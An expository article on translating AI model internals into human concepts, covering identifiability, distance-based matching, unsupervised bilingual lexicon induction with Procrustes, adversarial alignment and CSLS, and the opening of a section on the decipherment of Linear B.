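# Translating AI model internals into human concepts when more than one translation may fit

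## What makes a translation unique, ambiguous or impossible

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, and nobody assigns those numbers meanings. A researcher who wants to know what a model represents therefore has to work out which patterns of numbers match which human words. A rule for matching them is a translation in the broad sense that it assigns items in one system to items in another, as a bilingual dictionary does, but there is no existing dictionary to check it against.

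Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces a similar puzzle in philosophy to W. V. Quine's "radical translation" of 1960 and a 1974 paper by David Lewis. Lewis imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. The exercise is hypothetical for humans because nobody has a full record of a brain, but Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly all the computational facts about an AI model. The main difficulty is then to determine whether even complete data would fit one translation better than its rivals.

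### Activations as points in a space

A language model splits its input into short pieces of text called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A model can also place words or whole texts in an embedding space as vectors, which are lists of numbers too, so that similar items lie close together.

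The obvious guess is that each number in the list stands for one thing. It mostly fails. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. A more successful idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. On this view an activation h is roughly a sum of directions φ, each multiplied by a strength α:

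h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

How far h extends along φ₁ then shows how strongly that concept is present, and adding more of φ₁ should push the model's behaviour towards that concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, because researchers have also found concepts that no single direction captures.

Some concepts look more like regions. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proposes convexity as a shared way to describe human and machine concepts. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so any point between two examples of a cat also represents a cat. The days of the week are a well-studied case. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026),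 in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then pushed activations around this ring in the model Llama-3.1-8B. A small push changed the later layers little near each day but a great deal between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate regions rather than points on a continuous scale.

In the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, no axis has a special status. Rotating the whole space, together with everything that reads from it, leaves the computation unchanged, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own to translate. Rotation also preserves the distances between points. A space of activations can share these distances with a space of human similarity judgements, even if the two have different axes and different numbers of dimensions.

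### Matching four points by their distances

Suppose people place four temperature words on a scale, with freezing at 0, cold at 1, warm at 4 and hot at 6. A model has four activation patterns, P, Q, R and S, and a researcher knows how far apart the patterns are but not what they mean.

| Distance | Pair of words | Pair of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | freezing, cold | Q, S |
| 2 | warm, hot | P, R |
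| 3 | cold, warm | P, S |
| 4 | freezing, warm | P, Q |
| 5 | cold, hot | R, S |
| 6 | freezing, hot | Q, R |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to give the four words to the four patterns. Call one such matching π, so that π(i) is the word for pattern i. Write d for distances between patterns and d′ for distances between words. The misfit of a matching is the sum, over all six pairs, of

(d(i, j) − d′(π(i), π(j)))²

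and the best translation is the matching with the smallest sum. Here one can find it by hand. The largest distance joins Q and R, so these are freezing and hot in some order. The smallest joins Q and S, so these are freezing and cold in some order. Q is in both pairs and must be freezing, which makes R hot, S cold and P warm. The other distances agree and the sum is zero. No other matching reaches zero: all six distances differ, and any other matching lays at least one pair over a pair of a different length.

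Statisticians call this situation, in which only one answer fits, identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Identifiability therefore depends on both the evidence and the standards. The same four patterns could have only one translation given the distances between them, but several given only a list of which pairs are close.

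Suppose the temperature words are replaced with the four seasons, placed at the corners of a square in calendar order. Neighbouring seasons are all equally far apart, and the two opposite pairs (winter and summer, spring and autumn) are separated by the same, longer distance. If the model's patterns also form a square, eight of the 24 matchings fit exactly. The first pattern can match any of the four seasons. The pattern opposite it must then match the opposite season, and the last two can go either way round, giving eight matchings. Any two of these differ by a symmetry, a rearrangement that leaves every measured relation unchanged, so measuring the same distances more precisely would not help choose between them.

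Symmetry like the square's also occurs in real models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proves that such statistics make word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. Language models show the same circle. A perfectly even ring of twelve points fits onto another in 24 ways: twelve rotations, each forwards or backwards. Real rings are less even. Gupta and colleagues measured 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays, where equal spacing would give about 51. But this unevenness helps a translator choose between the matches only if the human concepts are unevenly spaced in the same way.

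Researchers can settle the square with anchors, which are correspondences known from outside the distances, but an anchor helps only to the extent that it breaks a symmetry. If the researcher learns which pattern is winter, the eight possible matchings shrink to two, since spring and autumn can still change places. Learning next which pattern is summer adds nothing, because the distances already implied it, but learning which one is spring leaves a single matching.

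Noise produces a milder ambiguity, in which the distances still differ but by too little to measure reliably. In the temperature example, two wrong matchings score 4: one swaps freezing and cold, and the other reverses the whole scale. Errors of slightly over half a unit in four of the six distances, all in the direction that favors the reversed scale, are enough to make it fit better than the true one.

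Crowding makes this worse. In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied n random points in d dimensions and a copy of them with noise of size σ added. They proved that when d is small compared with the logarithm of n, the whole matching can be recovered from distances if σ is well below n^(−2/d), and all but a share that shrinks to zero as n grows if σ is well below n^(−1/d). For a hundred points in a plane, those scales are a hundredth and a tenth of the points' spread. Wang and colleagues also showed that knowing the coordinates themselves would not relax these limits much. Adding dimensions does relax them, because the points have more room.

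### Three ways to go wrong

The procedure above always returns the matching with the smallest sum, even when the two sets are unrelated and no faithful translation exists. The only sign of the mismatch is that this sum stays high.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this case is common. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks, and even a shared label such as "sentiment" covers two somewhat different things. Their example is the 37th move of the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern for which they had neither a concept nor a word. Barez and colleagues allow for this case by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human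 description.

The remedy here is a richer vocabulary, and Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words. As a trial, they trained new word vectors for a language model and left the rest of it unchanged. One new word lets a user control the length of a reply, and another stands for the model's own concept of a good answer. A sceptic can object that existing words will describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to define a house each time. The disagreement matters less for translation than it seems, since neither side expects to match each machine concept to one existing word.

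The mismatch is often partial. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) applied the same sum of squared differences to real models, matching categories of images from a vision model to category names from a language model by distances alone. Well-chosen sets of fewer than 40 categories could give accurate matches, but adding certain categories made the matches inaccurate. A concept like freedom of speech may have no visual counterpart. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that one measure of agreement between vision and language models drops as the data grow denser, and points out that real images and captions do not pair off one to one. Vision and language models may share a broad layout but not the fine detail.

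A different problem arises when several faithful translations fit equally well, as with the seasons. New words don't help choose between them. That requires anchors, or further constraints that rule out the rivals. The problem also occurs outside geometry. Two models that pass texts to each other could swap the meanings of two words throughout and work as well as before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that non-identifiability is the common root of many failures in the field, and recommends showing all the equally good explanations instead of reporting an arbitrary one. For the seasons, that would mean publishing all eight matchings.

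The last possibility is that one translation is best but the search misses it. Four items can be matched in 24 ways, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in more than two billion billion. Finding the smallest sum is an example of the quadratic assignment problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. In a test by Schnaus and colleagues with ten image categories, two standard methods that improve a matching step by step got stuck at a poor one and labelled 34 and 38 per cent of the categories correctly. Two methods that reached the true minimum got all ten right every time, so the data were enough to determine the answer. Quirks of high-dimensional spaces, such as a few points that are the nearest neighbour of very many others, can also make a search go wrong.

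Better search can help find the right translation, but only within limits. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that data can determine a matching that no fast method can find. The task is to match the points in two sets that are imperfect copies of each other, knowing only which pairs of points within each set are close. As the sets and the dimension grow, the data can in principle determine the matching even when the copies resemble each other very faintly, but the computation needed to find it seems to increase as the resemblance weakens. The paper's algorithm relies on a few seed pairs, or anchors. It starts with none, so it tries every possible partner for a handful of points and keeps the guess that works best. Having anchors from the start can therefore save computation as well as remove ambiguity.

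Finding the minimum does not guarantee a correct translation either. With ten categories, Schnaus and colleagues could check every possible matching, so the search could not have missed the minimum. Yet with another language model, the best vision model on the same images still reached only 80 per cent accuracy.

### Checking a translation

A wrong translation can have a low misfit, so the researcher needs another check, such as a held-out test on material not used to build the translation. Suppose noise has left two candidates for the temperature scale, the true one and its reversal. A fifth word, cool, sits at 2 on the human scale, and the researcher has set aside a fifth pattern. The true translation predicts that this pattern lies 2 from Q and 4 from R. The reversed one predicts 4 from Q and 2 from R, which is off by far more than the noise that made the two candidates hard to tell apart.

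Held-out distances can't rule out a wrong translation, though, if they share the symmetry that makes it fit. For example, if the twelve months are added to the ring of seasons, a translation rotated by a quarter turn still matches a pattern at every position it predicts. An intervention can help identify the right translation by changing the internal state and testing whether behaviour changes as the translation predicts. If strengthening the supposed winter pattern makes the model write about heatwaves, the label is wrong.

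Chalmers connects this to two long-standing ideas about what gives a state its meaning. One is information, or what the state correlates with in the world, and the other is use, or what the state causes. Correlations are easy to find, and intervening on the state tests its use. He describes a network that other researchers had trained to play the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

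The model represents the time of day outside the weekday ring, which is evidence against translating a position between two days on the ring as a time of day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" do shift the activation slightly towards Tuesday, but Gupta and colleagues found that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of about the same size. They then gave the model sentences that break off just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and intervened on the activation. Moving it along the ring towards the next or previous day hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving it equally far in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

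A successful intervention does not rule out other translations. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

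## Word translation between languages without a dictionary

Human languages are a good place to test translation by geometry, because researchers can match two vocabularies by the layout of their word vectors, without a dictionary, and then check the matches against one. This task is called bilingual lexicon induction, and the main results with word vectors date from 2013 to 2022.

Word vectors are learned from text in a single language, without reference to any other. A training program reads a large corpus, such as the Spanish Wikipedia, and adjusts a list of typically 300 numbers for each word until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Yet in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the resulting spaces have similar layouts, even for languages as different as English and Vietnamese, according to *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues,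 2017). If "dog" lies close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday", then "perro" lies close to "gato" and far from "martes". Researchers call such spaces approximately isomorphic, meaning that the relations among their items are nearly the same, so one space can be laid over the other.

The coordinates don't match because each training run produces different axes. The translator has to find the rotation that aligns the two layouts.

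### Finding the rotation from known pairs

Start with the easier case, in which a seed dictionary gives n word pairs. Put the English vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the Spanish vectors of their translations in the same rows of a matrix Y. Mikolov's group used 5,000 pairs and looked for a matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y. In 2015 Chao Xing and colleagues got better translations by requiring W to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the space but leaves all lengths and angles alone. The problem is then to

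minimise ‖XW − Y‖ over all W with WᵀW = I

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Statisticians know this as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Since W preserves lengths, the size of XW is the same for every candidate, and the only thing left to improve is the overlap between the rotated English vectors and their Spanish partners. That overlap is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀXᵀY. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix XᵀY into an orthogonal matrix, a stretch along the axes and another orthogonal matrix, written UΣVᵀ. The best W keeps the two orthogonal matrices and drops the stretch:

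W = UVᵀ

To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by W and picks the Spanish word whose vector points in the most similar direction. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), while "gato" is at (0, 1) and "perro" at (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves both English words onto their Spanish translations. It also moves "wolf" from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), which is where one should look for "lobo". If the dictionary had contained only "cat" and "gato", a reflection that swaps the two axes would have fitted just as well, but it would have moved "wolf" to (0.8, 0.6). Each additional independent pair rules out some of the possible maps. In 300 dimensions, fixing W completely takes 300 independent pairs, and more if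 the vectors are noisy.

According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this method requires two spaces with the same number of dimensions, a linear relation between them, and a source of correspondences. Conneau and colleagues, mostly at Facebook AI Research, set out to remove the need for a dictionary.

### Starting with no pairs at all

Their idea was that if the English and Spanish clouds of points have the same shape, then under the right rotation nobody could tell a rotated English vector from a Spanish one. They trained a small neural network, the discriminator, to do exactly that. Given a vector, it outputs the probability that the vector is a rotated English one, and training lowers its loss

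L = −(average of log P(English) over rotated English vectors) − (average of log P(Spanish) over Spanish vectors).

Training adjusts W to lower the same loss with the two labels swapped, alternating these updates with updates to the discriminator. After each adjustment of W, a small correction moves it closer to an orthogonal matrix. Conneau and colleagues gave the discriminator only the 50,000 most frequent words of each language, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

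They also tried a simpler start, which lines up only the averages of the two clouds and their spread in each direction. This failed because a cloud known only by its spread along 300 axes looks the same after a flip along any of them, which leaves 2³⁰⁰ candidate alignments. The adversarial method can also use the finer shape of the clouds, such as dense clumps and empty regions.

This gives a rough rotation, which a refinement loop then improves:

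1. Rotate the English vectors with the current W.
2. Among the most frequent words, list the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour.
3. Treat this list as a dictionary and solve the Procrustes problem for a new W.
4. Go back to the first step.

The loop still works when many of the word pairs are wrong. The correct pairs all fit the same rotation, while unrelated errors fit different rotations and partly cancel out. In these experiments, most of the gain came from the first round, and further rounds usually added less than one percentage point.

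Conneau and colleagues tested the result on 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations for each word. From English to Spanish, the top candidate was correct for 81.7 per cent of words without a dictionary, against 81.4 per cent for Procrustes with 5,000 known pairs. The refinement loop can use more pairs than a fixed dictionary holds, which may explain why it matched Procrustes here. For languages more distant from English, Procrustes with the dictionary was more accurate, with 51.7 against 44.0 per cent for Russian and 42.7 against 32.5 per cent for Chinese.

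Without a dictionary, it is also hard to know when to stop training. Conneau and colleagues translated the 10,000 most frequent words, averaged the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation, and kept the mapping W with the highest average. In the run they plotted, this average rose and fell with the true accuracy, although it only measures how well the word vectors fit.

### Hubs

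Choosing the nearest neighbour works badly when a few points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of very many others and some points are the nearest neighbour of none. The usual way to detect this is to compute the k-occurrence count, N_k(y), which is the number of points that have y among their k nearest neighbours. When hubs are present, most of these counts are near zero and a few are very large.

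The table gives made-up cosine similarities between four rotated English words and four Spanish words. The bottom row gives the average of the two highest values in each column.

| | gato | perro | zorro | caballo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| dog | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| fox | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| horse | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Average of two highest | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

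All four English words have "perro" as their nearest neighbour, so its count N₁ is 4, the other three Spanish words have counts of 0, and three of the four translations are wrong. In those three cases, the correct translation is a close second. This also limits the refinement loop. If the loop accepts only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbour, it keeps "dog" and "perro" and gets no information from the other words.

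Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with a score they named cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For a rotated source vector x and a target vector y it is

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r_T(x) − r_S(y)

where r_T(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average between y and its K nearest source words. A hub is close to many words, so its r_S is high and its score drops.

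The last row of the table gives r_S for K = 2. The scores below omit r_T(x) because it is the same for every candidate in a row and doesn't affect their ranking. For "cat", perro now scores 2 × 0.75 − 0.80 = 0.70 and gato scores 2 × 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.80, so gato ranks first. The top translation is zorro for "fox" (0.76 against 0.64), caballo for "horse" (0.77 against 0.60), and still perro for "dog".

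On real vectors, with the rotation learned from a dictionary, CSLS raised accuracy from 77.4 to 81.4 per cent for English to Spanish. The largest gain was 7.2 points, for English to Esperanto. CSLS helped the rougher adversarial rotation more, raising Spanish-to-English accuracy from 71.3 to 79.7 per cent before refinement. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) combined CSLS with a cruder remedy, excluding from the refinement loop any target word whose count N₁ exceeds a threshold. This gave a small further gain.

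### Where the layouts differ

The good results came mostly from large European languages, with vectors made by the same algorithm from the same kind of text. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested other languages, algorithms and kinds of text. They first checked the assumption that the languages' vector spaces are isomorphic.

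Researchers drew a graph for each language, with a dot for each word and links between nearest neighbours. Two graphs are isomorphic if their dots can be paired so that the links match exactly. The graphs for the ten most frequent English words and their German translations were not isomorphic, and restricting the test to nouns didn't help. In ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one pair of graphs was isomorphic. However, the test is very strict, because a single changed neighbour is enough to fail it. English and Spanish fail it most of the time, even though the adversarial method translates well between them.

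Søgaard and colleagues therefore proposed a graded measure. Let A be the table with a 1 for each linked pair of words and 0 elsewhere, and D the diagonal table with each word's number of links. The matrix L = D − A is the graph's Laplacian, and its eigenvalues summarise the shape of the graph without depending on the order of the words. For each graph one finds how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90 per cent of the total, takes the smaller of these two numbers as k, and computes

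Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λ_k − μ_k)²

where λ and μ are the eigenvalues of the two graphs, largest first. Three words in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. Here k is 2 and Δ is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. Isomorphic graphs always give Δ = 0, but graphs with different links can also share all their eigenvalues, so a zero does not prove a match.

The next table shows Δ and the accuracy of the adversarial method, in per cent. It also shows the accuracy of a run that skips the adversarial start and instead uses all the words spelled identically in both languages as its seed dictionary.

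| Language pair | Δ | No known pairs | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6 | 24.4 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

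Translation accuracy without known word pairs falls as Δ rises, with a correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude, though this is based on only eight language pairs. Søgaard and colleagues computed Δ from words and their known translations, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them where no dictionary exists.

Alignment also depended on the source of the text and the training algorithm, not only on the language pair. The English–Spanish tests used 1.1 million sentences per language from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical documents. Alignment worked when the text in both languages came from the same source, but scored close to zero when it did not. The training algorithm mattered as much. The English vectors came from skip-gram, which learns to predict the words around a given word. When Søgaard and colleagues made the Spanish vectors with an algorithm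 that predicts a word from the words around it, accuracy fell from 81.9 per cent to zero. The new Spanish vectors agreed with human judgements of word similarity about as well as the old ones, but their layout no longer matched that of the English vectors.

Patra and colleagues measured the mismatch without a dictionary. The Hausdorff distance between two clouds of points is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest value this can take over all rotations and reflections. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they calculated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. The bound was 0.17 for English and French, 0.44 for English and Russian, 0.50 for English and Hindi, and 0.92 for English and Korean. The adversarial method's accuracy on the same pairs was 82.3, 44.0, 34.6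 and 5.1 per cent. Over all their pairs, the bound correlated more strongly with accuracy than the eigenvalue measure did (0.87 against 0.61).

### Why a few anchors rescue a failed run

In the Greek, Estonian and Finnish rows of the table, accuracy is practically zero without known pairs but between 28 and 43 per cent with identically spelled words. Both runs use the same vectors and look for the same kind of rotation, so a fairly good rotation existed and the adversarial search missed it. Søgaard and colleagues saw another sign of this when they tried different random starts, as about one run in ten on these languages did as well as the runs on Turkish.

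Patra and colleagues built a toy example of how the search goes wrong. Their points form two large clusters with smaller clusters inside them. Matching the overall distributions always put the large clusters in the right place, but in about half of the runs it found an orientation that mixed up the small ones. The mistakes on real words look similar. From English to Russian, matching without known pairs translated "aunt" as "grandmother", "Uruguay" as "Argentina" and "comedian" as "actor", choosing a related word instead of the correct one. A known pair inside each small cluster removes the confusion.

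Determining the rotation from anchors alone would take hundreds of them, but fewer are enough if they bring the search close enough for the refinement loop to find more correct pairs than wrong ones, because the loop then collects thousands. The benefit can therefore appear suddenly as anchors are added. When Patra and colleagues started the loop from 50 English–Spanish pairs, accuracy was 0.3 per cent, and from 500 pairs it was 81.6 per cent. From Spanish to English, 50 pairs were enough. Their own method, which combines the known pairs with adversarial matching and lets W depart somewhat from orthogonality, reached 82.1 per cent from English to Spanish with the same 50 pairs. On a set of English and German vectors where the adversarial method scored zero, using matching numerals as the seed list gave 47.2 per cent.

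The anchors can also include some wrong pairs. Identically spelled words include names and loanwords, but also false friends. In the English–Spanish test of Søgaard and colleagues, the adversarial method translated words with an identically spelled counterpart less accurately than other words. Such words still work as anchors, presumably because enough of the pairs are correct and the wrong ones don't consistently favor any other rotation. Even Greek, which has its own alphabet, has enough identically spelled words in its Wikipedia vocabulary.

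The largest comparison, *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019), translated words between 15 varied languages, from Catalan to Korean, in all 210 directed pairs. The runs without known word pairs used VecMap, then the most robust such method. For each word, VecMap sorts the similarities to all other words in the same language, then matches words across the two languages whose sorted lists look alike, so it needs no discriminator. A refinement loop follows. Gromov–Wasserstein matching, another way to start without anchors, directly compares the distances inside the two spaces.

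Vulić and colleagues scored translations by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 if the correct translation is the top candidate, ½ if it is second and ⅓ if it is third, then averages over words. Without known word translations, 87 of the 210 language pairs (41 per cent) failed, scoring 0.01 or below in all five restarts. These included every pair with Korean or Thai as the source. With 500 or 1,000 known word translations and the same refinement, none of the 210 failed, and every pair scored higher than without them, including pairs of closely related languages. From Finnish to Korean, the score rose from 0.000 to 0.192 with 500 known translations.

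Both the word pairs and the refinement loop were necessary. With 1,000 pairs and no loop, 41 of the 210 cases still scored 0.05 or below. Vulić and colleagues think earlier claims that unsupervised methods match supervised ones came from an unfair comparison, in which only the unsupervised methods used the loop. They also question the point of using no word pairs at all, since similar languages share words that can easily serve as anchors, and collections such as PanLex contain at least some word pairs for many of the other languages.

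### Are the languages or the training to blame?

Anchors raised the Finnish score from zero to 28 per cent, still far below Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues suspected that grammar was the cause. Finnish and Estonian often use word endings where English uses separate words, so one English word corresponds to many forms. The adversarial method still scored zero with a larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words.

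But languages unlike English also tend to have small Wikipedias. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) tried to separate the effect of language differences from the effect of limited training. Every experiment gave the aligner a seed dictionary, so that a bad starting point could not explain a failure. The cleanest experiment aligned English with English, matching each word with itself. One set of vectors came from the full Wikipedia, and the other came from a smaller sample or a shorter training run. Matching became perfect only with about a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rare ones, more than most small languages have in their Wikipedias. Poorly trained vectors can therefore make matching fail even when the two languages are the same.

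They then made translation into Spanish harder step by step to see how much of its lead over Basque would remain. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks for translation from English.

| Text used for both languages | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal size, same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
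| The same, with word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that training conditions account for most of the differences between languages, and that real linguistic differences account for part of the rest. The Basque figures support this less firmly than the English experiment does. The largest drop in the gap between Spanish and Basque came from removing word endings, which changes the grammar, and the gap shrank because Spanish got worse. In the comparison with Quechua, the gap shrank from 0.506 to almost nothing, but Spanish scored below 0.1 on a sample as small as Quechua's, so both languages were close to zero. The result does show that Spanish would be as hard to align as Quechua if it had as little text.

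If training causes much of the mismatch, one can change the training. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, added a penalty to the ordinary skip-gram loss:

loss = (1 − β) × skip-gram loss + β × mismatch with a fixed English space

The weight β was between 0.001 and 0.333, depending on the kind of penalty. Some penalties use known pairs, for example by solving the Procrustes problem for the seed words and penalising the distance that remains. Another uses no known pairs and doesn't specify which word should match which. It takes the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, computes the similarity of every two words within a language, sorts the two lists of similarities, and rewards a high correlation between them.

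With vectors trained on about a million lines of news or less, the best penalty with known pairs raised accuracy from 14.4 to 17.1 per cent for Ukrainian and from 15.2 to 16.9 for Bengali, but barely changed it for Tamil. The gains were larger when the English vectors came from a different program and from web text instead of news. In that case, alignment without known pairs found no correct translations in any of the three languages, but adding the penalty on sorted similarities raised accuracy to 13.5 per cent for Bengali, 13.1 for Ukrainian and 6.8 for Tamil.

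A space that training has pushed towards English is weaker evidence that the language had an English-like layout to begin with, and Marchisio and colleagues did not test how well the altered vectors serve their own language. They also found that the popular measures of isomorphism are unreliable for choosing between similar runs. Among their Ukrainian runs, accuracy was lower where the correlation between similarities was higher. The measures can still separate French from Korean.

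One could instead keep the vectors and allow a more flexible map. *LNMAP* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) uses two neural networks to recode each language's vectors, then connects the codes with a non-linear map learned from a seed dictionary. For languages with little text, a dictionary of 1,000 pairs gave scores about 18 points higher on average than a leading method with a linear map. For languages with plenty of text, linear recoding worked better than non-linear recoding. Training the non-linear maps adversarially, without known pairs, gave very unstable results. This is to be expected, because a more flexible map can fit two clouds of vectors together in many more ways and so depends more on known pairs to rule out the wrong ones.

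### Work since 2025

Researchers can now ask a multilingual language model for a translation. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of vocabulary across many languages, does this with instructions such as "answer in a single word". The wording affects the result enough that the test uses different instructions for different models. Researchers also still align vectors, partly on harder material and partly for new purposes.

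The old weaknesses remain on harder material. *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models* (2025) found that both the method of Conneau and colleagues and VecMap did much worse on specialised vocabularies, where each word occurs less often in the text, than on general vocabulary. Known pairs raised the first method's score above zero for English to Chinese, but made it much worse in some other cases, including legal terms from Chinese to English. Known pairs therefore help less reliably than the 2019 comparison suggested, at least when the vectors are poor. For English and Yoruba, *Edeflip* (2025) skipped the adversarial start because it took too much computing, and used a human-made dictionary instead.

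Closely related languages are easier to translate between, though not uniformly. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) reports an average F₁ score of 0.75 when training and testing on the same dialect. F₁ combines the share of proposed pairs that are right with the share of right pairs found. A model trained on Ripuarian, the dialect group around Cologne, scored 0.82 on Palatine German, slightly better than on Ripuarian itself. A model trained on Low German scored only 0.60 to 0.63 on the other dialects.

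Other work puts the technique to new uses. *TokAlign++* (2026) treats the token vocabularies of two language models as two languages and induces a lexicon between them to adapt a model to a new vocabulary. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looks for words that have no counterpart in another language, and tries the Procrustes rotation as one way to prepare the vectors. A review, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), describes aligning spoken words with written words without known pairs, which lets a system look up the text for a new recording. This method is still less accurate than alignment with known pairs.

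In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied whole language models rather than word vectors, using models that had each learned from text in only one language. They fed the models sentences that were translations of each other and compared the activations with a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation. Across 36 language pairs, the score in the last layer averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the translations no longer lined up.

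Their results also partly support both sides of the dispute over languages and training. The similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, as expected from the work on undertrained word vectors. But for models trained on equal amounts of text, the best predictor of similarity was how much the two languages differ in syntax. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64.

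Zhou and colleagues then used pairs of translated sentences to fit a Procrustes rotation from one model's activations to another's. They also fitted more flexible maps, which came closer to the target activations on average but were worse at picking out the right sentence.

Finally, they took an activation from the English model as it processed a question about a capital city, rotated it, and put it into the German model as it processed a different question. In most cases the German model's answer changed to the capital that the English model would have given, and the same held across five target languages. This showed that the second model can use the rotated activation, which agreement between distances could not have shown. The rotation depended on translated sentences as anchors, but a system called vec2vec does without them for embeddings of whole texts.

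## The decipherment of Linear B

Word vectors come with distances between them, but someone deciphering a lost script must first find out which relations among the marks matter. Bronze Age scribes wrote one such script, Linear B, on clay tablets in Crete and mainland Greece between about 1400 and 1200 BC. The archaeologist Arthur Evans dug up the first tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900, but nobody could read them until 1952, when Michael Ventris, a British architect, deciphered the script.

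The fullest account is *The Decipherment of Linear B* by Chadwick (1958), the classicist who became Ventris's partner that summer. Chadwick was hardly neutral, but readers can check his story against papers from the time. Ventris sent other scholars twenty Work Notes as he worked, including his mistakes. His letters to Chadwick survive in Cambridge, and Thompson (2019) studies them in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*.

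Decipherers often know either the language or the script. Old Persian cuneiform was an unknown script for a partly known language. Etruscan uses a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can pronounce it, but they understand little of it. The decipherers of Linear B knew neither the language nor the script, and they had no bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone.

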